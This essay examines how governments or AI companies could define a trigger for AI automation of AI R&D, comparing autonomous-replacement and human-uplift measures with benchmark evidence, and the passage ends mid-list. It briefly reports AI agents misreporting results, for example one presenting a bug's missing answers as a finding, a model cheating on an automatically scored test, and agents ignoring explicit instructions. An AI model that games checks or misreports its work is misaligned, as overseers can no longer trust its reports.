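# Autonomous Replacement and Human Uplift as Definitions of a Coding Automation Trigger

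## What a coding automation trigger is, and two ways to define it

A coding automation trigger is a condition that a government or an AI company sets in advance to tell when AI systems have taken over enough programming to speed up AI development. Once a company meets the condition, a stated response follows, such as a report to a regulator, an inspection or a pause. There are two ways to define the condition. One is based on whether an AI system can do engineering work with no human help, and the other on how much more people produce with AI than without it. A company can meet either definition without meeting the other.

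### How companies build AI models

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new and better AI systems. At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it includes trying out ideas on small models, training a large model, then training that model further on particular skills and testing it. Training a model means running a program with billions of adjustable numbers over enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. The largest training runs can last three months or more.

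Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on the easy problems first. An engineer writes the code that sorts the problems, starts two small training runs side by side, and works out why one crashed. The researcher then decides from the results whether the difference is real and worth a bigger test. In practice the two roles overlap, and one person often does both.

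Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and running code, now do much of the engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments that humans direct.

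### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Researchers have to write code to test almost every idea. If an experiment takes an afternoon to set up instead of two weeks, a researcher can try more ideas in a year, and a few of them will make the next model better. That model is better at programming, so the next round of experiments goes even faster.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the enlarged workforce produces better AI systems. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 wrote of an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the modern term, recursive self-improvement, to every degree of the process, from humans doing almost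 all the work to AI doing all of it. The software loop is one of three described in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. It gets most of the attention because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a race between extra labour and ideas that get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write it, for the case where AI does all the research, as

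dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ sets how much additional labour helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies all the labour, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, from three subfields of AI research, run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

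That condition is far from certain, since two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that reach well below 1. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that more labour cannot shorten. Ord emphasises the time each cycle of the loop takes, because the most explosive kinds of growth cannot happen unless that time can keep shrinking. The model also assumes full automation of research, which goes well beyond automating coding.

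### The parts of a trigger

A rule could require an outside auditor to give every new model the same fifty engineering jobs, and require a company to notify the government within a week if its model finishes forty-five of them without help. This rule has four parts: a thing to measure (jobs finished without help), a threshold (forty-five), someone who does the measuring (the auditor), and a consequence (the notice). The rule does not work if any part is missing. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI R&D, as worded by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The bill includes a thing to measure and a consequence, but "materially" is too vague a threshold for two inspectors to apply in the same way.

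AI companies already use the same structure for other dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names a worrying capability in advance, says how and when it will test for it, and ties the results to decisions about development or release.

The consequence of crossing a threshold can be mild or severe. IFP proposes that it should prompt the government and companies to consider moving staff and computing power from automated AI R&D to safety research, defences and useful applications. A pause is more severe, and Anthropic points out that a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

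Choosing who measures automation is awkward because the companies hold nearly all the evidence and would also face the consequences if the trigger were met. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track their own automation, governments build channels for confidential reports, and outside organisations estimate what they can from public sources.

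### Why set one before acceleration is obvious

Acceleration may be well under way before outsiders can see it. Companies often put new models to work on their own research before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, warns that an enormous speed-up could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

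Governments also move slowly compared with AI capabilities. A common measure of those capabilities is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic reports that its models' time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

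A trigger is also politically useful when people disagree about the forecast. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether AI progress would take off or level out, and Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. People with different forecasts can still agree on what should happen if a particular event occurs. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy makes this argument for such "if-then" commitments, and adds that they depend on accurate tests. However, the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulatory red lines are a good idea, and a badly placed threshold could slow useful work without any benefit.

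### Replacement and uplift

Toner and colleagues choose not to distinguish sharply between AI helping researchers and AI replacing them, because people and AI systems contribute in complicated mixtures. That is reasonable in a workshop report, but a trigger must be either met or not met, so its designers have to decide whether it measures help or replacement.

A company meets a replacement trigger when an AI agent can do defined engineering work without human help. In Anthropic's example of this kind of work, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem, access to the machines and little more than some text for context. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. One such success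 does not meet a replacement trigger, because the agent would have to do the whole range of defined jobs reliably.

A company meets an uplift trigger when AI multiplies human output, or the resulting pace of progress, by a set factor. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new Claude model, as with no AI. That estimate would have met a threshold of three, whether or not any agent could work alone, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Another of its figures, an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges per day, "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

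### Four laboratories

Four imaginary laboratories, each with 500 engineers, show how much the definitions can differ. In this example, a laboratory meets the replacement trigger if an agent can do an engineer's whole job for a week without correction, and the uplift trigger if its engineers produce at least five times what they would without AI.

| | Output less than five times as high | Output at least five times as high |
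|---|---|---|
| An agent can do the whole job alone | Laboratory A: the agent costs too much to use widely. Meets the replacement trigger only. | Laboratory C: the agent is cheap and works everywhere. Meets both. |
| No agent can do the whole job alone | Laboratory D: AI suggests snippets of code. Meets neither. | Laboratory B: engineers produce ten times as much and keep correcting their agents. Meets the uplift trigger only. |

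Suppose that an engineer at laboratory A costs $8,000 a week and an agent doing the same job costs $400,000. The laboratory keeps five agents running for emergencies. It spends $2 million a week on them, the cost of 250 more engineers, and gets 1% more work done. AI development there has hardly sped up, but the laboratory meets the replacement trigger because an agent can do the job.

The alarm may not be false. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Laboratory A's agent costs fifty times as much as a person, a gap that would close in under two years at the slowest of these rates and in about seven months at the fastest. Laboratory A would then be in the same position as laboratory C, even if its agent's abilities hadn't changed.

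In Laboratory B, 500 engineers work in mixed teams of people and AI agents, and produce as much as 5,000 engineers would without AI. Every day or two an agent misreads a goal or breaks something, and an engineer fixes it. If the engineers left, the work would go wrong within a week. A government that watched only for replacement would not be alerted to this laboratory, even though its engineering has sped up tenfold.

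Laboratory C has Laboratory A's agent at an ordinary price. Each engineer hands whole projects to dozens of copies. The laboratory meets both definitions, so the choice between them matters little. Laboratory D resembles Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, when staff copied short snippets from a chatbot window into their editors. Its engineers might work 20% faster.

A company can move from D to C through either A or B, and which trigger gives the earlier warning depends on the route. Based on its figures, Anthropic's route appears to be closer to B. In the spring of 2026, its staff reported large gains while still choosing the goals and reviewing the code. The move towards C may be quick. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

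### Coding, research and the pace of progress

A tenfold gain in engineering output at laboratory B does not necessarily make AI research there ten times as fast, because coding is only one part of AI R&D. A tenfold increase in the pace of AI progress is even less certain, because AI R&D is only one source of that progress. The pace of AI progress is how fast AI capabilities improve per year, from computing power and better methods together. Acceleration is a rise in that pace over an earlier baseline period.

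A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose coding takes up 40 of every 100 hours of AI R&D, and agents make it ten times faster. The same work then takes 64 hours, 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, so research as a whole goes about 1.6 times as fast. Suppose also that half of each year's progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power, and that methods improve in step with research. The pace of progress then rises by about 28%.

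The first of those losses is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck once agents wrote most of the code. But the work in the 60 slow hours could also speed up. Toner and colleagues describe this bottleneck scenario alongside two others, one in which AI takes over more and more of the remaining tasks until progress compounds, and another in which new kinds of work for humans keep appearing. We can't tell from a fixed percentage which of the three is right.

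The pace of progress can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. A company that doubles its number of chips may make faster progress with the same tools and staff. An uplift trigger based on the pace of progress therefore needs a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

Measurements from 2026 differ on how far gains in coding have sped up AI progress. In August, IFP reported limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI capabilities in general. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

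## When an AI counts as doing engineering work alone

The replacement trigger for the four imaginary laboratories was that an agent can do an engineer's whole job for a week without correction. An inspector would soon have trouble applying this trigger because it doesn't specify whether the agent may ask for a password, how good its code has to be or how much the week may cost. A usable replacement trigger has to specify the scope of the work, the human input allowed, the quality, the cost and the speed.

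### The five variables

The scope of the work can be a task, a job or a team. A task is one piece of work with an end, such as finding out why a training run crashed. A job is everything an engineer does over months, including work nobody writes down, like noticing that a colleague's plan won't work. A team's work includes several jobs and the coordination between them.

Success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another, even within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. A trigger for a whole job therefore needs a list of the job's tasks. Epoch AI has drafted one for AI R&D, with six categories and more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.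 Epoch AI compiled the list from published literature and brainstorming, and acknowledges that it may have missed some tasks.

No agent would meet a trigger that ruled out all human help, because someone always has to pay the bill and renew the access keys. *Transect* (2026) describes tests in which a human operator stands by in a chat app to fix operational problems but does not direct the research. This distinction between upkeep and direction is probably the most practical one, although the cases below are harder to classify this way.

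Quality covers both the standard the work meets and how often the agent meets it. A company might accept any code that passes its automatic tests, or it might require code as good as its average engineer's, or as good as its best engineer's. An agent could meet the lowest standard nine times in ten and the highest one time in ten, so a trigger has to include both a standard and a success rate.

The useful measure of cost is the price of a finished task, including failed attempts. If each attempt costs $50 and one in four succeeds, a finished task costs $200 on average, plus the time of whoever picks out the successful attempt. Total spending is less informative. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, which could be expensive or cheap depending on how much work the agents finish.

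Speed here means how long a task takes from start to finish. Running more copies can make up for slow agents when the tasks are independent, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, as is common in research.

### The superhuman coder

The AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of how AI might come to automate its own development, has a much more exact definition than "an engineer's whole job". Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls an AI system a superhuman coder if the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks span every human researcher's area of expertise and include implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which matter most.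 Speed is measured by how long a task takes, so an agent that types slowly but makes fewer mistakes could qualify.

The definition specifies scope, quality, cost and speed. It has no clause about human input, so the reader has to infer any limit on it from the idea of an agent "accomplishing" a task.

The definition of a superhuman coder also contains an output multiplier. Under it, a laboratory with 500 engineers could use a twentieth of its computing budget to run 15,000 agents, each working at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. That is the coding capacity of 450,000 copies of the best engineer, or 900 for every engineer it employs. So a company could meet a trigger based on the superhuman coder only if it also had the means to multiply its coding output hundreds of times over, even though the trigger appears to test only for replacement.

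The multiplier is only potential, though, because the definition concerns what the company *could* run. A company would still have a superhuman coder if it left its agents idle or if its experiments were all waiting for chips. An uplift trigger, by contrast, concerns the output that people actually get.

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated how far apart the parts of the definition are. They started from an agent that had reached the top of a research engineering benchmark and listed the gaps between it and a superhuman coder as a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before. The table gives their median estimates, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, next to those of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

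| Gap | What the agent must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Finish month-long projects with 80% reliability, at human cost and speed, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Do the same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
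| Parallel projects | Handle separate projects whose code has to fit together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Close the gaps that nobody thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

An agent that had crossed the first five gaps could do a leading company's coding projects about as cheaply and quickly as people do. On these medians, a trigger set at that point would go off at least six months before one set at the superhuman coder. The two thresholds differ mostly in the output multiplier. The estimates are uncertain (Lifland's 80% interval for cost and speed runs from 1 to 48 months) and date from April 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic have since published a new model. The order of the milestones is still useful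 to anyone drafting a trigger, because each row is a possible threshold.

### Four hard cases

The rule should cap human time per unit of work instead of requiring none. An agent that works alone except for one question a week fails a literal test of "no human help". But if each answer takes an engineer 15 minutes, one engineer working a 40-hour week can support 160 such agents, and the trigger should cover that case.

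A cap on minutes isn't quite enough either, because the time a reply takes doesn't show how much it contributed. An engineer who replies "yes, use the bigger cluster" has added almost nothing, while one who replies "drop it, that effect isn't real" may have saved the project in less time. The company would have to keep a record of the questions, and the auditor would have to read a sample and discount any agent that depends on people for direction.

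Reliability causes more trouble, because the labour an agent saves depends on whether its failures are easy to spot as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent completes 95 of 100 tasks, each of which would take an engineer a day. If the agent flags its five failures, the engineer redoes them and spends 5 days instead of 100. If the failures look just like the successes, the engineer has to check everything. At two hours a check, that takes 25 days, plus 5 to redo the failures. The saving in labour drops from a factor of twenty to a little over three.

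An AI agent can fail at a task and still produce work that looks successful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who read only the write-up might well have believed it. An agent like this has replaced the engineer who does the task, but the company still needs an engineer to check the work. A sensible test of whether an AI does engineering work alone is whether the company would use its work without anyone reading it first.

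An agent that works alone at twenty times the human cost is a milder version of laboratory A. If an engineer costs $8,000 a week, the agent costs $160,000. It would meet a trigger that had no clause on cost, but it would fall far short of the superhuman coder. Running 15,000 such agents would cost $2.4 billion a week, which would be 5% of the computing budget only if the whole budget were about $2.5 trillion a year. Such an agent can do the engineer's work but would not replace the engineer in practice. As with laboratory A, the trigger should record the agent's price, which may soon fall.

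So far, most of the evidence on cost suggests that AI agents are cheaper than people. Lifland and Jurkovic judged from METR's data in early 2025 that agents were about 30 times cheaper on the median test task. Those tasks were short, and a company can spend more on a hard task by buying extra attempts.

The last case, an agent that works alone only on tasks a person has specified, already exists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This counts as replacement if the trigger applies to individual tasks, but not if it applies to the whole job, because people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and turning a vague worry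 into a well-defined task is a good part of a senior engineer's job.

However, a person can specify a task in more or less detail. The table of gaps has one way to grade this, ranging from clear instructions and tests that the code must pass to a loose description of what the project should deliver. A trigger could limit what the person may provide, for instance to one paragraph and no tests.

### How testers measure autonomy

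By 2024, AI companies' safety policies named the automation of AI R&D as a capability to watch for, but few tests for it existed. That year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built one. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. For each problem, both groups had the same starting solution, machines and way to score their progress. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

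Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of those solutions achieved almost nothing, but the test counted the best result from many runs. This is fair when a program can score every attempt, but it would overstate the ability of an agent whose work a person had to judge.

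Automatic scoring was also vulnerable to cheating. Lifland and Jurkovic left one of the seven problems out of their forecast because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found a prompt that got the model to attempt it honestly.

METR's next measure, the time horizon, replaced the contest with a common scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of software tasks, including RE-Bench and 66 new short tasks. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, METR records how long each task takes a human expert, estimates how an AI model's chance of success changes with that length, and defines the model's time horizon as the length at which the chance is 50%.

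The curve in the middle step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half whatever β is. The fit chooses the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. In 2025 this gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

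By early 2026, the figures were far higher and much less certain. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, also with a wide interval.

The intervals are wide because the tests had become too easy. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. Estimating a 50% point precisely requires many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. When a model passes nearly every task, its 50% point falls at a length where the set has very few tasks, so a couple of lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more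 often guesses than measurements.

A trigger set at a number of hours depends heavily on those human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain and found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, the check also found that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon behind a 12-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. If horizons double every four months, such an error would move the date on which a company crosses a fixed threshold by about five months in either direction.

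The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

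Even perfect measurements would not settle how long a horizon amounts to replacement. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote a single definition of the superhuman coder, then had to decide what horizon on METR's tests would correspond to it. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, a factor of 80 apart. The 10-year figure is so high partly because test tasks are tidier than real work, so an agent would need a longer horizon on the tests to handle the same job at a company. On real work, with human times set by the best people, a horizon of six months was considered enough.

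A more basic problem for a government relying on METR's published figures is that they would omit any model a company kept for its own research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new estimates, covers only public models, and METR skips some of those for lack of capacity. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also objects that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, the software through which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do most of their programming, even though much of the gain in practical ability during 2025 came from such software. The trigger should require a test of the whole system that engineers use.

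### Ten tasks in a row

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon does not mean that anyone can leave the agent alone for 12 hours. If a project consists of ten such tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can start, the chance that all ten succeed is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. If β in the curve above is 1, a round number for illustration, and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks and completes ten in a row about one time in nine. For an even chance of completing ten in a row, it needs a 93% success rate on each, which it reaches on tasks of about 52 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the tasks can be no longer than about 7 minutes.

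The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody retries a failed task, but in real projects tasks can be retried. If a program can tell the agent that an attempt has failed, and the agent gets three independent tries at each task, its success rate per task rises from 50% to 87.5%. Its chance of completing the whole chain rises from 1 in 1,024 to about one in four. That is still too low for the agent to work unattended, and the improvement is unavailable where no program can recognise a failure.

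Figures from inside companies suggest that real work is harder than the tests. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, which puts their 50% horizon on such work at perhaps three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, and implies internal figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

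Naam extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's tests, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Some of the work people give to agents may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Still, if three hours at 50% success and 12 minutes at 80% are both roughly right for OpenAI, success there declines much more gradually with task length than in the example above, where the 80% length was a quarter of the horizon. Agents would then fail fairly often on short tasks too, and splitting a project into small tasks would help less than the curve implies.

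### Why the measurements are getting harder

In November 2026 METR published an update to its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update presents the evidence from public models and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

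Adding longer tasks restores data at the long end of the curve, but it makes human completion times harder to measure. If a task takes an expert three months, timing ten experts on it takes two and a half years of skilled labour, and the model is out of date by the time they finish. METR therefore estimated the human completion times for many of the new tasks instead of measuring them. These estimates carry the kind of error that ErnestScribbler found could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3.

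Open-ended tasks more closely resemble the parts of research that no program can score, so people have to grade them. In one METR task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential improvement continued. Newsroom America attributes the difference to training, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, works best when a computer can confirm the result immediately and is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction.

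One number now covers two different situations. A trigger for coding can still use tasks with automatic checks, as long as someone keeps making longer ones. A trigger for research as a whole would need expert judges, who are slow and scarce and don't always agree.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Another approach is to give the agent real work and have the employer mark the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch marked their work against the requirements it would apply to a person. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

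The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments anyone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if it had come from an employee.

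Epoch ran the test again in November with six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This test sets a high standard of quality, and its tasks are realistic in scope, unlike METR's coding tasks. It is also small, and most of its tasks come from the work of a research institute rather than an AI company's engineering department. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task once AI masters it, the average score covers only the remaining tasks and can stay below 100% forever, even as less of the job is left for people. A trigger built on this kind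 of test should count the tasks that the company has handed over to AI.

### Shadow evaluations

Epoch's tasks were short pieces of office work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole research project. They took the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, had an agent try to answer it, and asked people who wrote the paper to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human team without seeing the team's findings. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the problem.

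They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how controllable they are, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for running experiments on rented chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send its drafts to AI reviewing tools.

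People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, to extend the deadline by a day (included in the six days), and to ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this steered the research, though a strict rule on human input would not allow the extension or the rewrite request.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory, ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and assembled finished papers. Apart from the software bug, they got past every technical obstacle themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

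The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the ones the human authors started with, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

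Some of these failures have little to do with research taste. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. An engineer who ignored written instructions this way would soon lose the job, so the claim that the agents "did all of the engineering" is better evidence that they can replace an engineer on a task than in a job.

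Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred method. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the failures were due to one model or set-up. Both models have since been superseded, so the rejections are evidence only about what AI could do in mid-2026. Follow-up runs with stronger models are planned.

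For a replacement trigger, the larger uncertainty is how much of the work at a leading AI company resembles these projects. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If most of it is raising scores, agents that can handle the engineering already cover a large part of AI R&D. If it depends on asking good questions and abandoning bad ones, a company could meet a replacement trigger for engineering while its researchers' judgment still determined how fast its research advanced.

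## What human uplift multiplies

As long as researchers' judgment determines the pace of research, a government may learn more from how much AI adds to their work than from what an agent can do alone. An uplift trigger sets a threshold for that contribution, such as 2x. But people use "uplift" for at least five quantities, and a company can double one while another hardly changes.

| Quantity | What 2x means |
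|---|---|
| Volume of code | Engineers add twice as many lines to the company's software as they used to |
| Speed uplift | The work people did with AI would have taken them twice as long without it |
| Value uplift | A person's total output is worth twice as much as it would be without AI |
| Labour uplift | Without AI, all the researchers would have to work at twice their normal speed to achieve as much |
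| Pace of AI progress | AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they used to in two |

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

A company can count lines of code automatically. But an engineer who replaces 300 lines with 100 that do the same job has improved the software and lowered the count. Speed uplift and value uplift are closer to what a government wants to know, but unlike a line count, both require a guess about what people would have done without AI.

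Labour uplift applies to a whole research staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it serial labour acceleration. The paper defines it as the number X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have everyone work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

A 2x labour uplift at a laboratory with 500 researchers is equivalent to all 500 working at double speed, which Redwood Research considers much more useful than 1,000 people working at normal speed. Extra staff, like extra copies of an agent, can't do much to shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

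Labour uplift can also be higher than the gain in the company's total output. Suppose chips are so scarce that doubling everyone's speed would raise output by only 40%. AI tools that raise output by 40% then have a labour uplift of 2x.

The ambiguity of "double" arose in Anthropic's safety policy. In February 2026 the policy included a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. Redwood Research roughly estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a labour uplift of about 5x, so this threshold is much higher than one based on doubling productivity.

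Even with the right quantity, a reader can get the arithmetic wrong. In an example from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9x. Twice that pace means two such gains in one year, which multiply to 81x, not the 18x a reader would get by doubling the 9.

### The choice of tasks

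Speed uplift depends on which tasks are compared, because people take on different work once AI makes some of it faster. Suppose an engineer's core task is running an experiment, which takes 8 hours without AI and 4 hours with it. A possible side task is building an interactive dashboard of the results. The dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the experiment and takes 10 hours to build without AI and half an hour with it.

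Without AI, the engineer skips the dashboards and completes 4.5 experiments in a 36-hour week. With AI, an experiment and its dashboard together take 4.5 hours, so the engineer completes eight of each. There are now three ways to calculate the uplift:

- **Speed on the old work:** the 4.5 experiments took 36 hours and would now take 18, so the uplift is 2x.
- **Speed on the new mix:** eight experiments and eight dashboards would have taken 144 hours without AI and now take 36, so the uplift is 4x.
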